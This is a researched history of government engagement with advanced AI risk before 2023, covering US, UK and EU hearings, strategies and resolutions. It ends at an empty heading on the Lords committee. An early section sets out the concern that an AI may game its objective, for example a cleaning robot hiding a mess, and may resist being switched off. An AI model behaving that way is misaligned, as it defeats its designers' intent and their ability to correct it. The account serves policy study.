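# Government engagement with advanced AI risk before 2023

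## The risk, the policy frames and the kinds of official document

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the White House's National Science and Technology Council, advised that long-term concerns about super-intelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) said that the government took the long-term risk of non-aligned general AI "seriously".

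Most of what governments wrote about the extreme risks of artificial intelligence before 2023 falls between those positions. It was a small part of their output on AI, which dealt mainly with growth, research funding, jobs, privacy and discrimination. Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) counts 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020 and 68 by the end of 2022. There were also hearings, expert reports, draft laws and military doctrine. Any of these could include a sentence about machines escaping human control, and the weight of that sentence depends on what the writer meant by the terms and on the kind of document it appears in.

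### Terms and the argument for worry

AI has no agreed definition. The UK government defined it as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially machines that learn from data how to do so. Nearly all the systems officials dealt with were narrow AI, which does one kind of work, such as translating text or recognising images. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. In 2016 the US National Science and Technology Council described a "broad chasm" between the two and expected general AI to take at least decades, while noting that experts' forecasts ranged from 2030 to centuries away.

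Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human intelligence in nearly every field. One proposed route to it is an "intelligence explosion", in which a capable system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on. The Council doubted that this was likely, or even possible, and also thought it plausible that AI would surpass human intelligence gradually.

Advanced AI risk means the danger of very large harm, including loss of human control, from AI much more capable than the systems of the time. The AI need not be general in the strict sense. A system that beat people only at breaking into computer networks could do enormous damage. The UK government later made the same point in general terms, saying that risk comes from what a model can do and how people use it, regardless of how many tasks it can do as well as a person.

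A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a national or global scale, from which recovery may still be possible. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In December 2022 the US Congress added a narrower definition of existential risk to the U.S. Code, covering only extinction, and classed events that would significantly set back civilisation worldwide as global catastrophic risks.

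Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its designers or users intend. This is difficult partly because engineers don't write out the rules for a task in machine learning, the method behind most recent progress. Instead, they choose a mathematical model, often with hundreds of millions of adjustable parameters, and an objective function, which is a formula that scores the model's results. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the score. The finished model may work very well without anyone being able to explain simply why, and it can fail in strange ways. The Council gave the example of image-labelling models that identify random noise as a particular object with high confidence.

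The argument for concern is that designers can seldom write down everything they want, so the score they give a system to maximise is a stand-in for their real aim, and the system can raise it in ways they never meant. A cleaning robot might cover up a mess instead of removing it. In a weak system this is a fixable nuisance, but a more capable system will find more such shortcuts, including some that its designers can neither foresee nor detect. A system that maximises future reward also gets more of it if nobody can switch the system off, almost regardless of what the reward is for. If such a system outperformed people at planning, persuasion or computer security, they might be unable to stop or correct it, and if it also ran important infrastructure, the harm could be worldwide.

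Outsiders sent White House officials the main steps of this argument in 2016. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) contains extracts chosen by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the problem and so had an interest in which letters it picked. The robot example came from X, Google's experimental laboratory. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the subject well known, listed overly literal objectives and resistance to interruption among four topics ready for research funding.

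Others wrote in to disagree. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can acquire a will and consciousness. That misses the argument, which assumes only a badly specified objective and a system competent at pursuing it. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main learned society, had a better objection. He wrote that successes on narrowly structured problems had given the public a false impression of general intelligence, and that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, did not want officials using alarming language about a risk that nobody could quantify. Smith's and Hagemann's objections concern the risk's likelihood and timing more than its mechanism. In the same letter, Smith called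 for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and conceded that it was still unclear how to build moral values into machines.

### AI progress, 2012–2022

How strong the objection about timing looked depended a good deal on the year.

- 2012: Deep learning, a form of machine learning that passes data through many layers of simple computing units, began to dominate image recognition. On a leading test the best error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, against a human rate of about 5 per cent, according to the National Science and Technology Council.
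- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. The White House announced its AI initiative two months later.
- Mid-2020: The American company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write simple computer code after seeing a few examples, without separate training for each task.
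- November 2022: OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a conversational system built on a successor to GPT-3, to anyone with a web browser.

GPT-3 was the most relevant system to the question of general AI. In 2016 the Council had described narrow AI as a collection of separate problems, each of which seemed to need its own methods. Researchers had also told White House staff which developments might signal that general AI was getting closer: a single system handling a wider range of loosely structured tasks, one method replacing several, or learning that carries over from one application to another. GPT-3 showed some of all three, though only in text. Britain's 2021 strategy gave the most prominence to DeepMind's AlphaFold, an impressive but narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins. ChatGPT was released a month before the end of 2022, so almost everyone who wrote an official document on AI in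 this period did so without having used anything like it.

### The competitiveness frame and the ethics frame

A policy frame is a way of defining a problem that also affects which answers seem sensible. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges*, takes the idea from the policy scholars Martin Rein and Donald Schön, who describe a frame as a story about what needs fixing and how to fix it. Two such frames recur in official writing on AI.

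In the competitiveness frame, AI is a contest between countries for growth, talent and military advantage. Some countries win and the rest fall behind, and the remedies are research money, skilled workers, data and computing power. Ulnicane points out that this language was in use long before it was applied to AI. American officials used it about Soviet space technology in the 1950s and Japanese industry in the 1980s. The economist Paul Krugman objected in 1994 that countries do not compete as companies do, since one country can gain from another's advances. The language persisted, including outside government. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a yearly survey from Stanford University, introduced its chapter on national strategies by predicting that AI would shape "global competitiveness" for decades.

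In the ethics frame, AI is a source of harm to rights, fairness, privacy and accountability, and the remedy is a set of principles. A typical example is the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group used fundamental rights to derive five principles, such as doing no harm and respecting human autonomy, and turned these into ten requirements, including non-discrimination, transparency, safety and human oversight.

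Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to buy software that reads chest scans and chooses which patients a specialist sees first, and the best product is foreign. An adviser working in the competitiveness frame asks why no domestic firm made it, and may recommend that the government open hospital records to local start-ups, fund more doctorates and ease visas for engineers. An adviser working in the ethics frame asks whether the software misses disease more often in groups that were rare in its training data, whether patients can get an explanation, and who is responsible for mistakes. This adviser may recommend an audit and a right of appeal. These are all reasonable questions, but neither adviser has any particular reason to ask whether the developer could control a far more capable and more general successor.

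Governments usually combined the frames. British ministers called their country an "AI superpower" in a strategy that also discussed their worries about bias and accountability. The European group argued that ethics would make "responsible competitiveness" possible by winning users' trust. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found economic competitiveness among the aims of 95 per cent of the national strategies it examined. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 strategies and found that 71 supported national AI research, a standard remedy in the competitiveness frame, and 68 backed ethical use of AI. Their sample runs to the end of 2025, so it is only a rough guide to the earlier years. They also found much less agreement on human-rights goals and on giving the public a say, which suggests that governments adopted ethical language more readily than the measures needed to put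 it into practice.

### Kinds of document and how far they commit a government

Official documents on AI differ in who wrote them and whether anyone has to act on them. The kinds below are ordered from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Kind of document | Who writes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | Anyone: companies, academics, campaigners, private citizens | Nobody |
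| Report of a committee or advisory group | Legislators, or experts whom a government appoints | Nobody, though ministers may owe a reply |
| Government strategy | Ministers, departments and agencies | The government, politically but not usually in court |
| Standing risk plan | Officials responsible for emergencies | The departments that have to prepare |
| Law or budget | The legislature, often on a government's proposal | Everyone within its terms, including officials |

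Written evidence causes the most confusion, because it often sits on a government website under a government title. When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on AI in June 2016, it capped replies at 2,000 words and warned that it might post them online unchanged. Felten and Lyons (2016), two White House technology officials, reported that it received 161 replies from individuals, academics, non-profits and industry. The office released them in a single file, the *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), with its own name on the cover. Respondent 9 asks whether anyone there has seen *Terminator*. Respondent 10 welcomes "our new arificial [sic] overlords". Hagemann, whose letter is also in the file, dismisses doomsday scenarios as material for science fiction and high-school debating clubs. The replies contradict one another,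 so they cannot all represent the White House's view.

In 2018, US officials collected comments for a new research plan from respondents including OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA. NITRD, the federal programme for computing research, posted the replies with a notice that they do not represent the views of the US government. Britain's select committees, cross-party groups of parliamentarians who examine an area of policy, also generally publish the written evidence they receive, and it stays online permanently, according to Parliament's guide *Give evidence to a select committee*. Parliament's name on such a page shows that a committee accepted the text, but not whether its members agreed with it.

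Evidence of this kind establishes that an argument had reached officials by a certain date, but showing that it influenced them requires a second document. The White House report of October 2016 discusses the open problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere that X had recommended in its submission. This is consistent with the submission having influenced the report but does not prove it, because the same officials had co-hosted a workshop on AI safety and control in June and could have learned of the paper there.

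Committee reports carry more weight, because legislators have heard the evidence and agreed on recommendations. These are still "not binding on the Government", in the UK Parliament's words. Ministers are expected to answer them within two months, according to Parliament's procedural note *Government response to the decision made by the Home Affairs Committee*, and the government states its position in that answer. One example is the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which a minister presented to Parliament as a command paper. Even a resolution of the whole House of Commons cannot compel a minister to act unless the law provides for it, as Sir Bernard Jenkin, who chaired the Commons committee on the constitution, explained in a statement published by the UK Parliament.

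Advisory groups are separate from the governments that appoint them, though the two are easily confused. The more independent a group is, the less its report can reveal about what the government itself thinks. The 52 members of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence received their mandate from the Commission and help from its staff, but they stated in their draft that it was neither an official Commission document nor legally binding. Under the U.S. Code, federal advisory committees only advise, and the responsible official or agency decides. Congress also requires safeguards against undue influence by the authority that appoints the members.

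A strategy states the government's own policy. Parliament, the press and the opposition can hold ministers to it, but a citizen can seldom sue over a broken promise, and the next administration can drop it. How firmly a strategy commits the government depends largely on its verbs. In its 2021 strategy, the UK government promised to publish a framework on the availability of data within three months, and anyone could check whether it had. It also promised to "consider", in a year or more, which government datasets it might release for AI models, which it could do just by discussing them.

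A strategy may mention a danger once and never again. A standing risk plan, such as a national risk register, ranks higher because it creates recurring work. Officials have to assess each listed emergency, decide who prepares for it and reassess it at each revision, whether or not the current minister is interested.

Laws and budgets commit a government most firmly, though not always to anything specific about AI. The American statute of December 2022 that defines existential risk, now in the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on global catastrophic risk within a year and every ten years after that. Congress listed "emerging technologies" among the threats, along with pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, but did not name AI. Spending is another check on stated priorities. The UK government put its investment in AI since 2014 at more than £2.3 billion,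 excluding defence. The items it listed included £250 million each for a health-service AI laboratory and for connected and self-driving vehicles, and up to £100 million for doctoral training. The list was incomplete, but it included nothing specifically for advanced AI risk.

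## The earliest official mentions of superhuman AI, 2003–2017

The US Congress mentioned superhuman AI in a 2003 act on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The debate over the act is the earliest official discussion of superhuman AI found so far, but earlier ones may exist. Archive searches find only the phrases people think to look for. A search for "superintelligence" would miss all the passages quoted below, which use phrases such as "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" or "an intelligence superior to ours". Older documents may use other phrases, and some exist only on paper or in languages that nobody has searched.

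A match, like a piece of written evidence, shows only that officials had access to the idea by a certain date. Proving that anyone acted on it would take something like a budget line, an instruction or a new staff position.

### An American nanotechnology law, 2003

On 9 April 2003 the US House Committee on Science held a hearing on H.R. 766, a bill to organise and fund federal nanotechnology research. The transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), opens with a background note for members that describes a 2000 *Wired* article by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans "an endangered species". According to the note, many experts thought this better suited to science fiction.

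Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, used his five minutes to talk about machine intelligence. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" and pointed out that less than a decade had passed between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear explosions and the need for a non-proliferation regime. He then asked each witness how many years it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence surpassing that of any known human, advising them to pick a number large enough that nobody would hold them to it.

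Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on AI, said 26 years, or 2029. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, said 45 years. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, said 25 to 30 years and was surprised that the question had come up. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, hoped it would never happen and asked why public money should go towards "an eventual race of post-humans".

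These forecasts were hardly independent. Sherman had just reminded everyone that Kurzweil expected it in about 30 years, and the witnesses could hear each other's answers. In his written statement, *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil relied on extrapolation. He wrote that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade, and that computers would have more computational capacity than the brain within a couple of decades. He also expected scientists to be completing the reverse engineering of the brain by then, but a trend in component size cannot establish that. Colvin told the committee that such possibilities were too distant to study accurately. She wanted the money to go to research on whether nanoparticles harm people.

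The exchange was about whether new beings would replace people or merge with them, not about alignment. Sherman thought genetic engineering might be the greater worry. He told a reporter that nobody knew whether computer scientists could build a machine that was "self-aware and ambitious", whereas genetic engineers start with material that is already both. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce made much the same mistake in 2016 about what a machine needs to be dangerous.

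When the committee considered amendments to the bill, Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, proposed reserving 5 per cent of the research money for studying social and ethical implications. Colvin had suggested something similar at the hearing, where she guessed that less than 1 per cent of nearly a billion dollars a year was going to such work. The committee voted the proposal down, according to The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). It accepted another Sherman amendment, which SpaceNews described as clarifying that research on societal concerns would include the implications of "non-human intelligence".

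The final Act, as published on the federal site GovInfo, lists the activities of a national nanotechnology programme. The tenth is to ensure that researchers and officials consider ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns. Congress gave as examples the possible use of nanotechnology in enhancing human intelligence and in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human ...". The second example almost certainly comes from Sherman's amendment.

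This is a statute, the strongest kind of document in the previous section's ranking. But the duty was only to ensure that somebody considered the subject, and only so far as nanotechnology was involved. Congress also ordered a review of the programme every three years, and the National Research Council's *Statement of Task* for the review begins with technical accomplishments. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* explains that the Act's funding authorisations ended with the 2008 financial year, although many other provisions have no expiry date. The clause on superhuman AI was still in the 2018 edition of the U.S. Code, but this is little evidence of its influence, because clauses of this sort stay in force until Congress repeals them.

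### A congressional study of the singularity, 2007

A congressional study released four years later is better evidence of what the clause achieved. In March 2007 Jim Saxton, the senior Republican on the Joint Economic Committee, which has members from both houses, released the committee's 20-page staff study, *Nanotechnology*. The Foresight Institute's *Visionary Congressional report on nanotechnology* names Joseph V. Kennedy, a senior economist, as the apparent author.

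Kennedy listed four generations of nanotechnology products, following the American science official Mihail Roco, and added a possible fifth under the heading "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)". The term refers to a point at which technical progress becomes so fast that life afterwards is unrecognisable. He identified three assumptions behind predictions of it: that material demand and competition will keep driving technology forward; that AI will become good enough to speed up science, until machines make discoveries too complex for humans; and that technology can solve most of today's problems, if necessary through the computers people eventually build. He did not say whether he accepted these assumptions.

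Kennedy wrote, incorrectly, that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where its growth rate is almost infinite. An exponential quantity grows by the same percentage in every period. To reach infinity at a finite date, that percentage has to keep rising, as it does when growth is proportional to the square of the quantity. Kennedy's second assumption could produce such a rise if better machines make the next improvement come faster, but the past growth of computing power does not show that this will happen.

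Kennedy also summarised Joy's fear that AI would produce "an intelligence superior to ours, which may not act solely in our interest", which is close to how the problem is stated today. He thought Joy was far more likely to be right about the direction of technology than about its bad effects because, in his view, technology's benefits had always greatly outweighed its dangers and society had eventually found ways to manage even the worst of them. He also could not see how society could avoid the danger Joy described without giving up the benefits of automation.

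The first reason extrapolates from technologies whose failures people could still correct, but Joy was worried about a technology whose failure might leave them unable to do so. The second reason is harder for people who share his worry to answer, though it presents the choice as all or nothing and leaves out the possibility of making the machines safer.

The study is most useful as evidence of what Kennedy's colleagues were discussing. He reported "relatively little serious debate among policymakers" over long-term existential threats, and said they mainly discussed the health effects of nanoparticles and public participation. He knew about the 2003 Act, since he cited it. Judging by Nanowerk's *U.S. Congress sees bright future for nanotechnology* (2007), Saxton presented the study as good news about medicine, energy and computing.

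### Existential risk in a British science report, 2014

The British contribution was more careful. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who advises ministers on science, publishes a report each year, and the 2014 report was about innovation and risk. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), the tenth of twelve chapters in the accompanying volume of evidence, set out the dangers of engineered diseases and AI. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord were both at the University of Oxford. A notice at the front of the volume said that the contributors' views were not the policy of any government.

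They first argued that the risks people create are probably larger than natural ones. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out each century, their chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or just under 2 per cent, so the true risk is probably lower. They repeated the calculation for *Homo erectus*, an ancestor that survived for 18,000 centuries, using a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. They again gave a result below 2 per cent; the correct figure is nearer 3, but this doesn't affect the argument. There is no such long record of survival alongside nuclear weapons or anything invented since, and President Kennedy had put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

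The evidence on AI came from two sources, which conflicted. In 2012 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median reply gave a 50 per cent chance of such machines by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2070. Respondents put a 60 per cent chance on the consequences being good or extremely good and an 8 per cent chance on an existential catastrophe. By contrast, a panel of about 20 leading researchers, convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2009, was generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control.

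Beckstead and Ord had limited trust in both the survey and the panel. Only 29 of the 100 researchers had answered the survey, and being an expert in building AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting its effects on society. They complained that the panel had included no one who was worried, had given no reasons for its scepticism and had associated the concern with science fiction. They concluded that nobody could rule out a genuine risk, and they asked the government to investigate it and to include long-term risks from AI in its horizon scanning, the routine search for early signs of change.

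Many far-fetched dangers would meet the standard of "cannot rule out". They answered that even a very small chance of an existential catastrophe can be unacceptable because the harm would be so great. They limited this argument to risks with "a sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility", but did not say how an official should recognise one. Their reply to optimism like that in Kennedy's study is more persuasive: society learned to manage most technologies through trial and error, and cannot do that with a risk if it might not survive the first error. They also expected prevention to be politically difficult, because everyone, including people not yet born, would share the benefits, while a few industries and their regulators would bear the costs.

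Publishing the chapter in an official volume brought the argument to the government's scientific office but required nothing of the government. Ord was still asking for more expertise in AI and other emerging risks in his later submission to Parliament, *Written evidence (RSK0033)*. By then he thought better foresight was not enough, and he proposed eight new units within departments, each with two to six civil servants, to take responsibility for particular risks.

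### The European Parliament's robotics resolution, 2016–2017

Of the bodies covered here, only the European Parliament had members who publicly edited a sentence about human survival, and the edits are on file. Its Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robots in 2015, according to the Parliament's study of the proposals, *European civil law rules in robotics*. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and guides it through Parliament.

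Her draft of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, dated 31 May 2016, dealt mostly with questions such as who pays when a self-learning robot injures someone. Like other resolutions, it gave its reasons in recitals, which begin with "whereas", and made its requests in numbered paragraphs. According to Recital I, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, this could threaten humanity's capacity "to control its own creation" and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species".

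Five amendments to that recital came in during October 2016, in a file that the European Parliament published with the members' names.

| Version | When AI might surpass people | Threat to control and survival |
|---|---|---|
| Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | Within a few decades | Stated |
| Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg | Whole recital deleted | Deleted |
| Voss | Within a few decades | Deleted |
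| Dzhambazki | Within a few decades | Kept, but "at some future point" and only without close monitoring |
| Marias | Within a few decades, "to some degree" | Kept |
| Delvaux's own amendment | "In a long-term perspective" | Kept |
| Committee's report, January 2017 | "In the long-term" | Deleted |
| Parliament's resolution, February 2017 | "In the long-term" | Deleted |

The result appears to combine Delvaux's date with the cut proposed by Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat. All that remained was a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The proposers gave no written reasons, so it is unclear whether they thought the threat false, too remote or out of place in a text on liability. The committee also removed the draft's promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, which Delvaux and other members had proposed deleting. It kept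 the reference to Frankenstein's monster in the first recital.

The committee softened the sentence before the report left committee. Gènéthique's *European Parliament* (2017) reports that 17 of the 21 members present backed the amended text on 12 January 2017, and the committee's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) already contains the milder wording. That same month, Future Timeline (2017), a website about the future, still mistakenly quoted the original line about the survival of the species as the committee's view.

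Parliament deleted the threat from the recitals, but its requests shifted towards long-term risk. In May 2016 Delvaux had asked for research programmes with "short-term verification" of their results, to show what the real risks and opportunities were. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), adopted on 16 February, instead asked the Commission and member states to stimulate research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities". Another new paragraph called it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". The same paragraph also discusses the emotional attachment of children and elderly people to robots, so it may have been written with care homes in mind more than superintelligence.

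The threat to humanity did not become the main dispute at the end either. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) reported that Delvaux was pleased with the vote but disappointed that a right-wing coalition had refused to take account of possible job losses.

The resolution could only request a law, because under the EU treaties the European Commission decides whether to propose one. The draft had called for the creation of a European agency for robotics and AI, but in the final text Parliament only asked the Commission to "consider" designating one. In the plenary debate, Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, called the report crucial on the legal questions that robots and AI raise, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The Commission appointed its expert group on AI in 2018 and proposed a law on AI in 2021.

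## UK parliamentary inquiries and the evidence they took, 2016–2020

Two UK parliamentary inquiries dealt with AI in this period. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held one in 2016, questioning AI researchers in the same month that Delvaux finished her draft for the European Parliament. A House of Lords committee held the other and reported in 2018. Both committees received evidence that general AI could matter enormously and that governments should prepare for it early, but their reports dealt mostly with more immediate problems.

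### How an inquiry works

A select committee picks a subject and publishes a list of questions, which anyone may answer in writing. The members then choose a few people to question in person, and Parliament publishes a transcript. Staff help prepare a draft report, the members agree on a text, and the government replies. Sometimes the whole House debates the report.

An argument can drop out of an inquiry at any of these stages. In March 2016 the Commons committee asked about the workforce, economic opportunities, research funding, and "social, legal and ethical issues". Loss of control fitted only under the last heading, where it competed with privacy, bias and driverless cars.

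The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) reports that the committee began its inquiry because the government, when asked, could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee received 67 written submissions, including one from a group of 61 primary-school children, and questioned 12 witnesses.

### The written case for looking further ahead

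Four organisations that study extreme risks sent a joint submission: the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge; the Global Priorities Project, a policy group linked to the Oxford institute; and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. They asked for a "Warnock-Style" commission, named after the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose official inquiry into in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in the early 1980s was followed by a permanent regulator. The Oxford Martin School (2016), which housed the Future of Humanity Institute, reported that the institute also wanted industry and government regulators for AI, and a standing body of researchers, ethicists, companies and ministries.

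The comparison with Warnock is imperfect. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, so her committee was examining a technique doctors already used, whereas a commission on general AI would have had no existing technology to examine. But she also proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, decades before anyone could keep them alive that long, which is closer to what the four organisations had in mind. A speaker used the example again in a Lords debate on superintelligent AI published by Parallel Parliament (2026), but mistakenly praised Warnock's committee for setting a standard long before science made IVF possible.

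Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made the most specific request. Price's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* began with the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, who in 1965 tried to estimate the economic value of an "ultra-intelligent machine". Good took a figure of 100 thousand million pounds for what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the economy, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

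Price thought that people knew little more about the effects of such a machine than Good had, but that the incentives had changed because each step towards one was now commercially valuable. He saw a risk that any official body would keep putting short-term issues ahead of long-term ones. He therefore asked for a permanent body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, with an explicit duty to monitor and advise on "the long-term future of AI".

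### What witnesses told the MPs

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee heard first from four scientists and engineers on 24 May, according to its *Oral evidence* (2016). Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, apologised before asking what he called "the 'Terminator' question", whether there was any danger, "even in the middle distance", of AI getting out of control. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, replied that science fiction would distract MPs from jobs and growth. Nick Jennings, from the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, said nobody in the room would be troubled by it in their lifetime. When Stringer pointed out that they were not ruling it out, Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, said proper regulation would head off such scenarios "right away".

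Nelson's answer fits badly with what he and Jennings had said a few minutes earlier. Jim Dowd, another Labour MP, had asked how anyone could put adequate safeguards on software that keeps learning. Jennings said that researchers did not really know how to do this in general, and Nelson agreed that it was a fundamental problem. A regulator cannot enforce a safety test that does not exist. Jennings gave a better reason for calm, that nobody knew how to build such a machine either, but this does not show that building one would take more than a lifetime.

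Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, who sat on the second panel, was less certain about timing. He said that across several surveys the average expert gave even odds of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of it in the 2020s. He warned that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it. The evidence had other weaknesses. Price had cited the survey by Müller and Bostrom. Beckstead and Ord had already worried about its low response rate, and Bostrom directed Cotton-Barratt's institute.

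He advised the MPs not to try to settle long-term questions through legislation, but to check that any rules they made for current systems would still work if the systems became far more powerful. He also wanted the government to support research on making machines act in line with human interests. Reasonable people disagreed about how hard this would be, he said, so nobody should assume that it was easy. With most technologies he would have thought it too early for such research, since it is easier to study something that exists, but he made an exception for AI because its effects could be so extreme.

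The subject came up again on 28 June, at a hearing mostly about jobs and skills. Tania Mathias, a Conservative, asked how anyone could verify that a learning system was still working as intended, and called this "the Hollywood question". According to the transcript published by UK Parliament, Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, disagreed with her label and called it a critical question for his field. He criticised deep learning, then the most successful technique, because he thought it made verification harder. Mathias then asked whether anyone could build intelligence aligned with human values. Osborne said the difficulty was understanding what human values are, and that the field had advanced by choosing problems with clear right and wrong answers. Mathias replied that "you cannot have Tibetan AI", and the chair soon moved on to the next panel.

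Osborne returned to the same committee in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, as Cherwell's *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI* reported. Michael Cohen, a doctoral student who appeared with him, told MPs that superhuman AI "could kill everyone", according to The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told*.

The jokes in the 2016 transcripts are weak evidence that MPs found the whole idea silly. A member may bring up *Terminator* out of worry, for fun, or to let an expert reassure the public, and committee staff often suggest questions. Stringer pressed the point twice after the first answer, which suggests he was not just joking. Nicola Blackwood, the Conservative chair, spoke of drawing everyone back from "the apocalyptic abyss", but about half an hour later she asked Cotton-Barratt whether research on verification was short of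 people or simply premature. A transcript shows what members thought worth asking in public. The report is better evidence of what they believed because they had to agree on it, although Blackwood had left the committee by then.

### What reached the October report

The committee discussed general AI in one paragraph of its introduction. Members wrote that general AI did not yet exist, citing Price among others, and that there was "continuing debate" about when it might arrive and whether it was possible. They quoted an article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever".

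Members came closest to the problem of control in a passage on verification, which used Osborne's testimony and mentioned two pieces of research from June 2016. One, by DeepMind and Oxford academics, described a "kill switch", a way to interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid the interruptions. The other was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which had also reached the White House. The passage reads as an account of the engineering of the time, and members did not connect it to the possibility of a system too capable for anyone to interrupt.

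The committee's main recommendation on governance was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which resembles what the researchers had asked for. The committee cited the joint submission's "Warnock-Style" commission a few paragraphs before proposing its own. However, the idea had other supporters. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had called for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February. Jennings, who thought general AI was very distant, had also recommended Warnock as a model because her inquiry had engaged the public early. Cotton-Barratt had been lukewarm when Matt Warman, a Conservative, asked whether AI needed its own ethics council. He thought the data ethics council that the government was already planning might be about right for the moment.

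The commission also differed from Price's proposal in the respect he cared about most, which was that the body should deal explicitly with the long term. The MPs wanted it to examine "recent and potential developments", set principles and foster public debate. Price expected distant problems to be neglected under such a broad remit. The MPs also asked it to advise on any regulation needed to set "limits to its progression", meaning AI's progress. This could have covered a halt to dangerous research, but they did not explain what limits they had in mind.

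Cotton-Barratt, one of the long-term researchers who gave evidence, told the MPs that Britain was "world-leading" in studying these questions, naming his own institute and its counterparts in Cambridge. The committee repeated the claim almost unchanged in its conclusions, calling the UK "world-leading when it comes to considering the implications of AI". His remark was about a few academics working on extreme risks, but the committee presented it as a British advantage over other countries.

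### The government's reply

The Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and the proposed host of a British AI ethics board, wrote to the committee nine days after the report appeared and offered to take a leading role. Tech Monitor called this "a big step forward" for the board, but the offer did not commit the government. In a letter published by 10 Downing Street (2016), Theresa May, the prime minister, mentioned the committee's case for a government strategy and its emphasis on science and engineering skills.

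The formal reply came on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, about a month after the usual two-month limit. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* claimed that the government had announced that it intended to create the commission, and presented this as a result of the institute's evidence. In a Royal Society statement (2017), two fellows who led a data-governance project for the Royal Society and the British Academy were more guarded, welcoming only a "signal" that ministers would draw on expertise.

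In March 2015 a minister had promised a leadership council for robotics, but when the committee asked why it did not exist, the government replied that "things have moved on". The government did not set up the standing commission at the Turing Institute either, and instead created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In its 2018 reply to the Lords, the government gave the centre the job of studying the effects of data and AI and meeting businesses' need for "clarity and certainty around data use".

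### The Lords committee, 2017–2018

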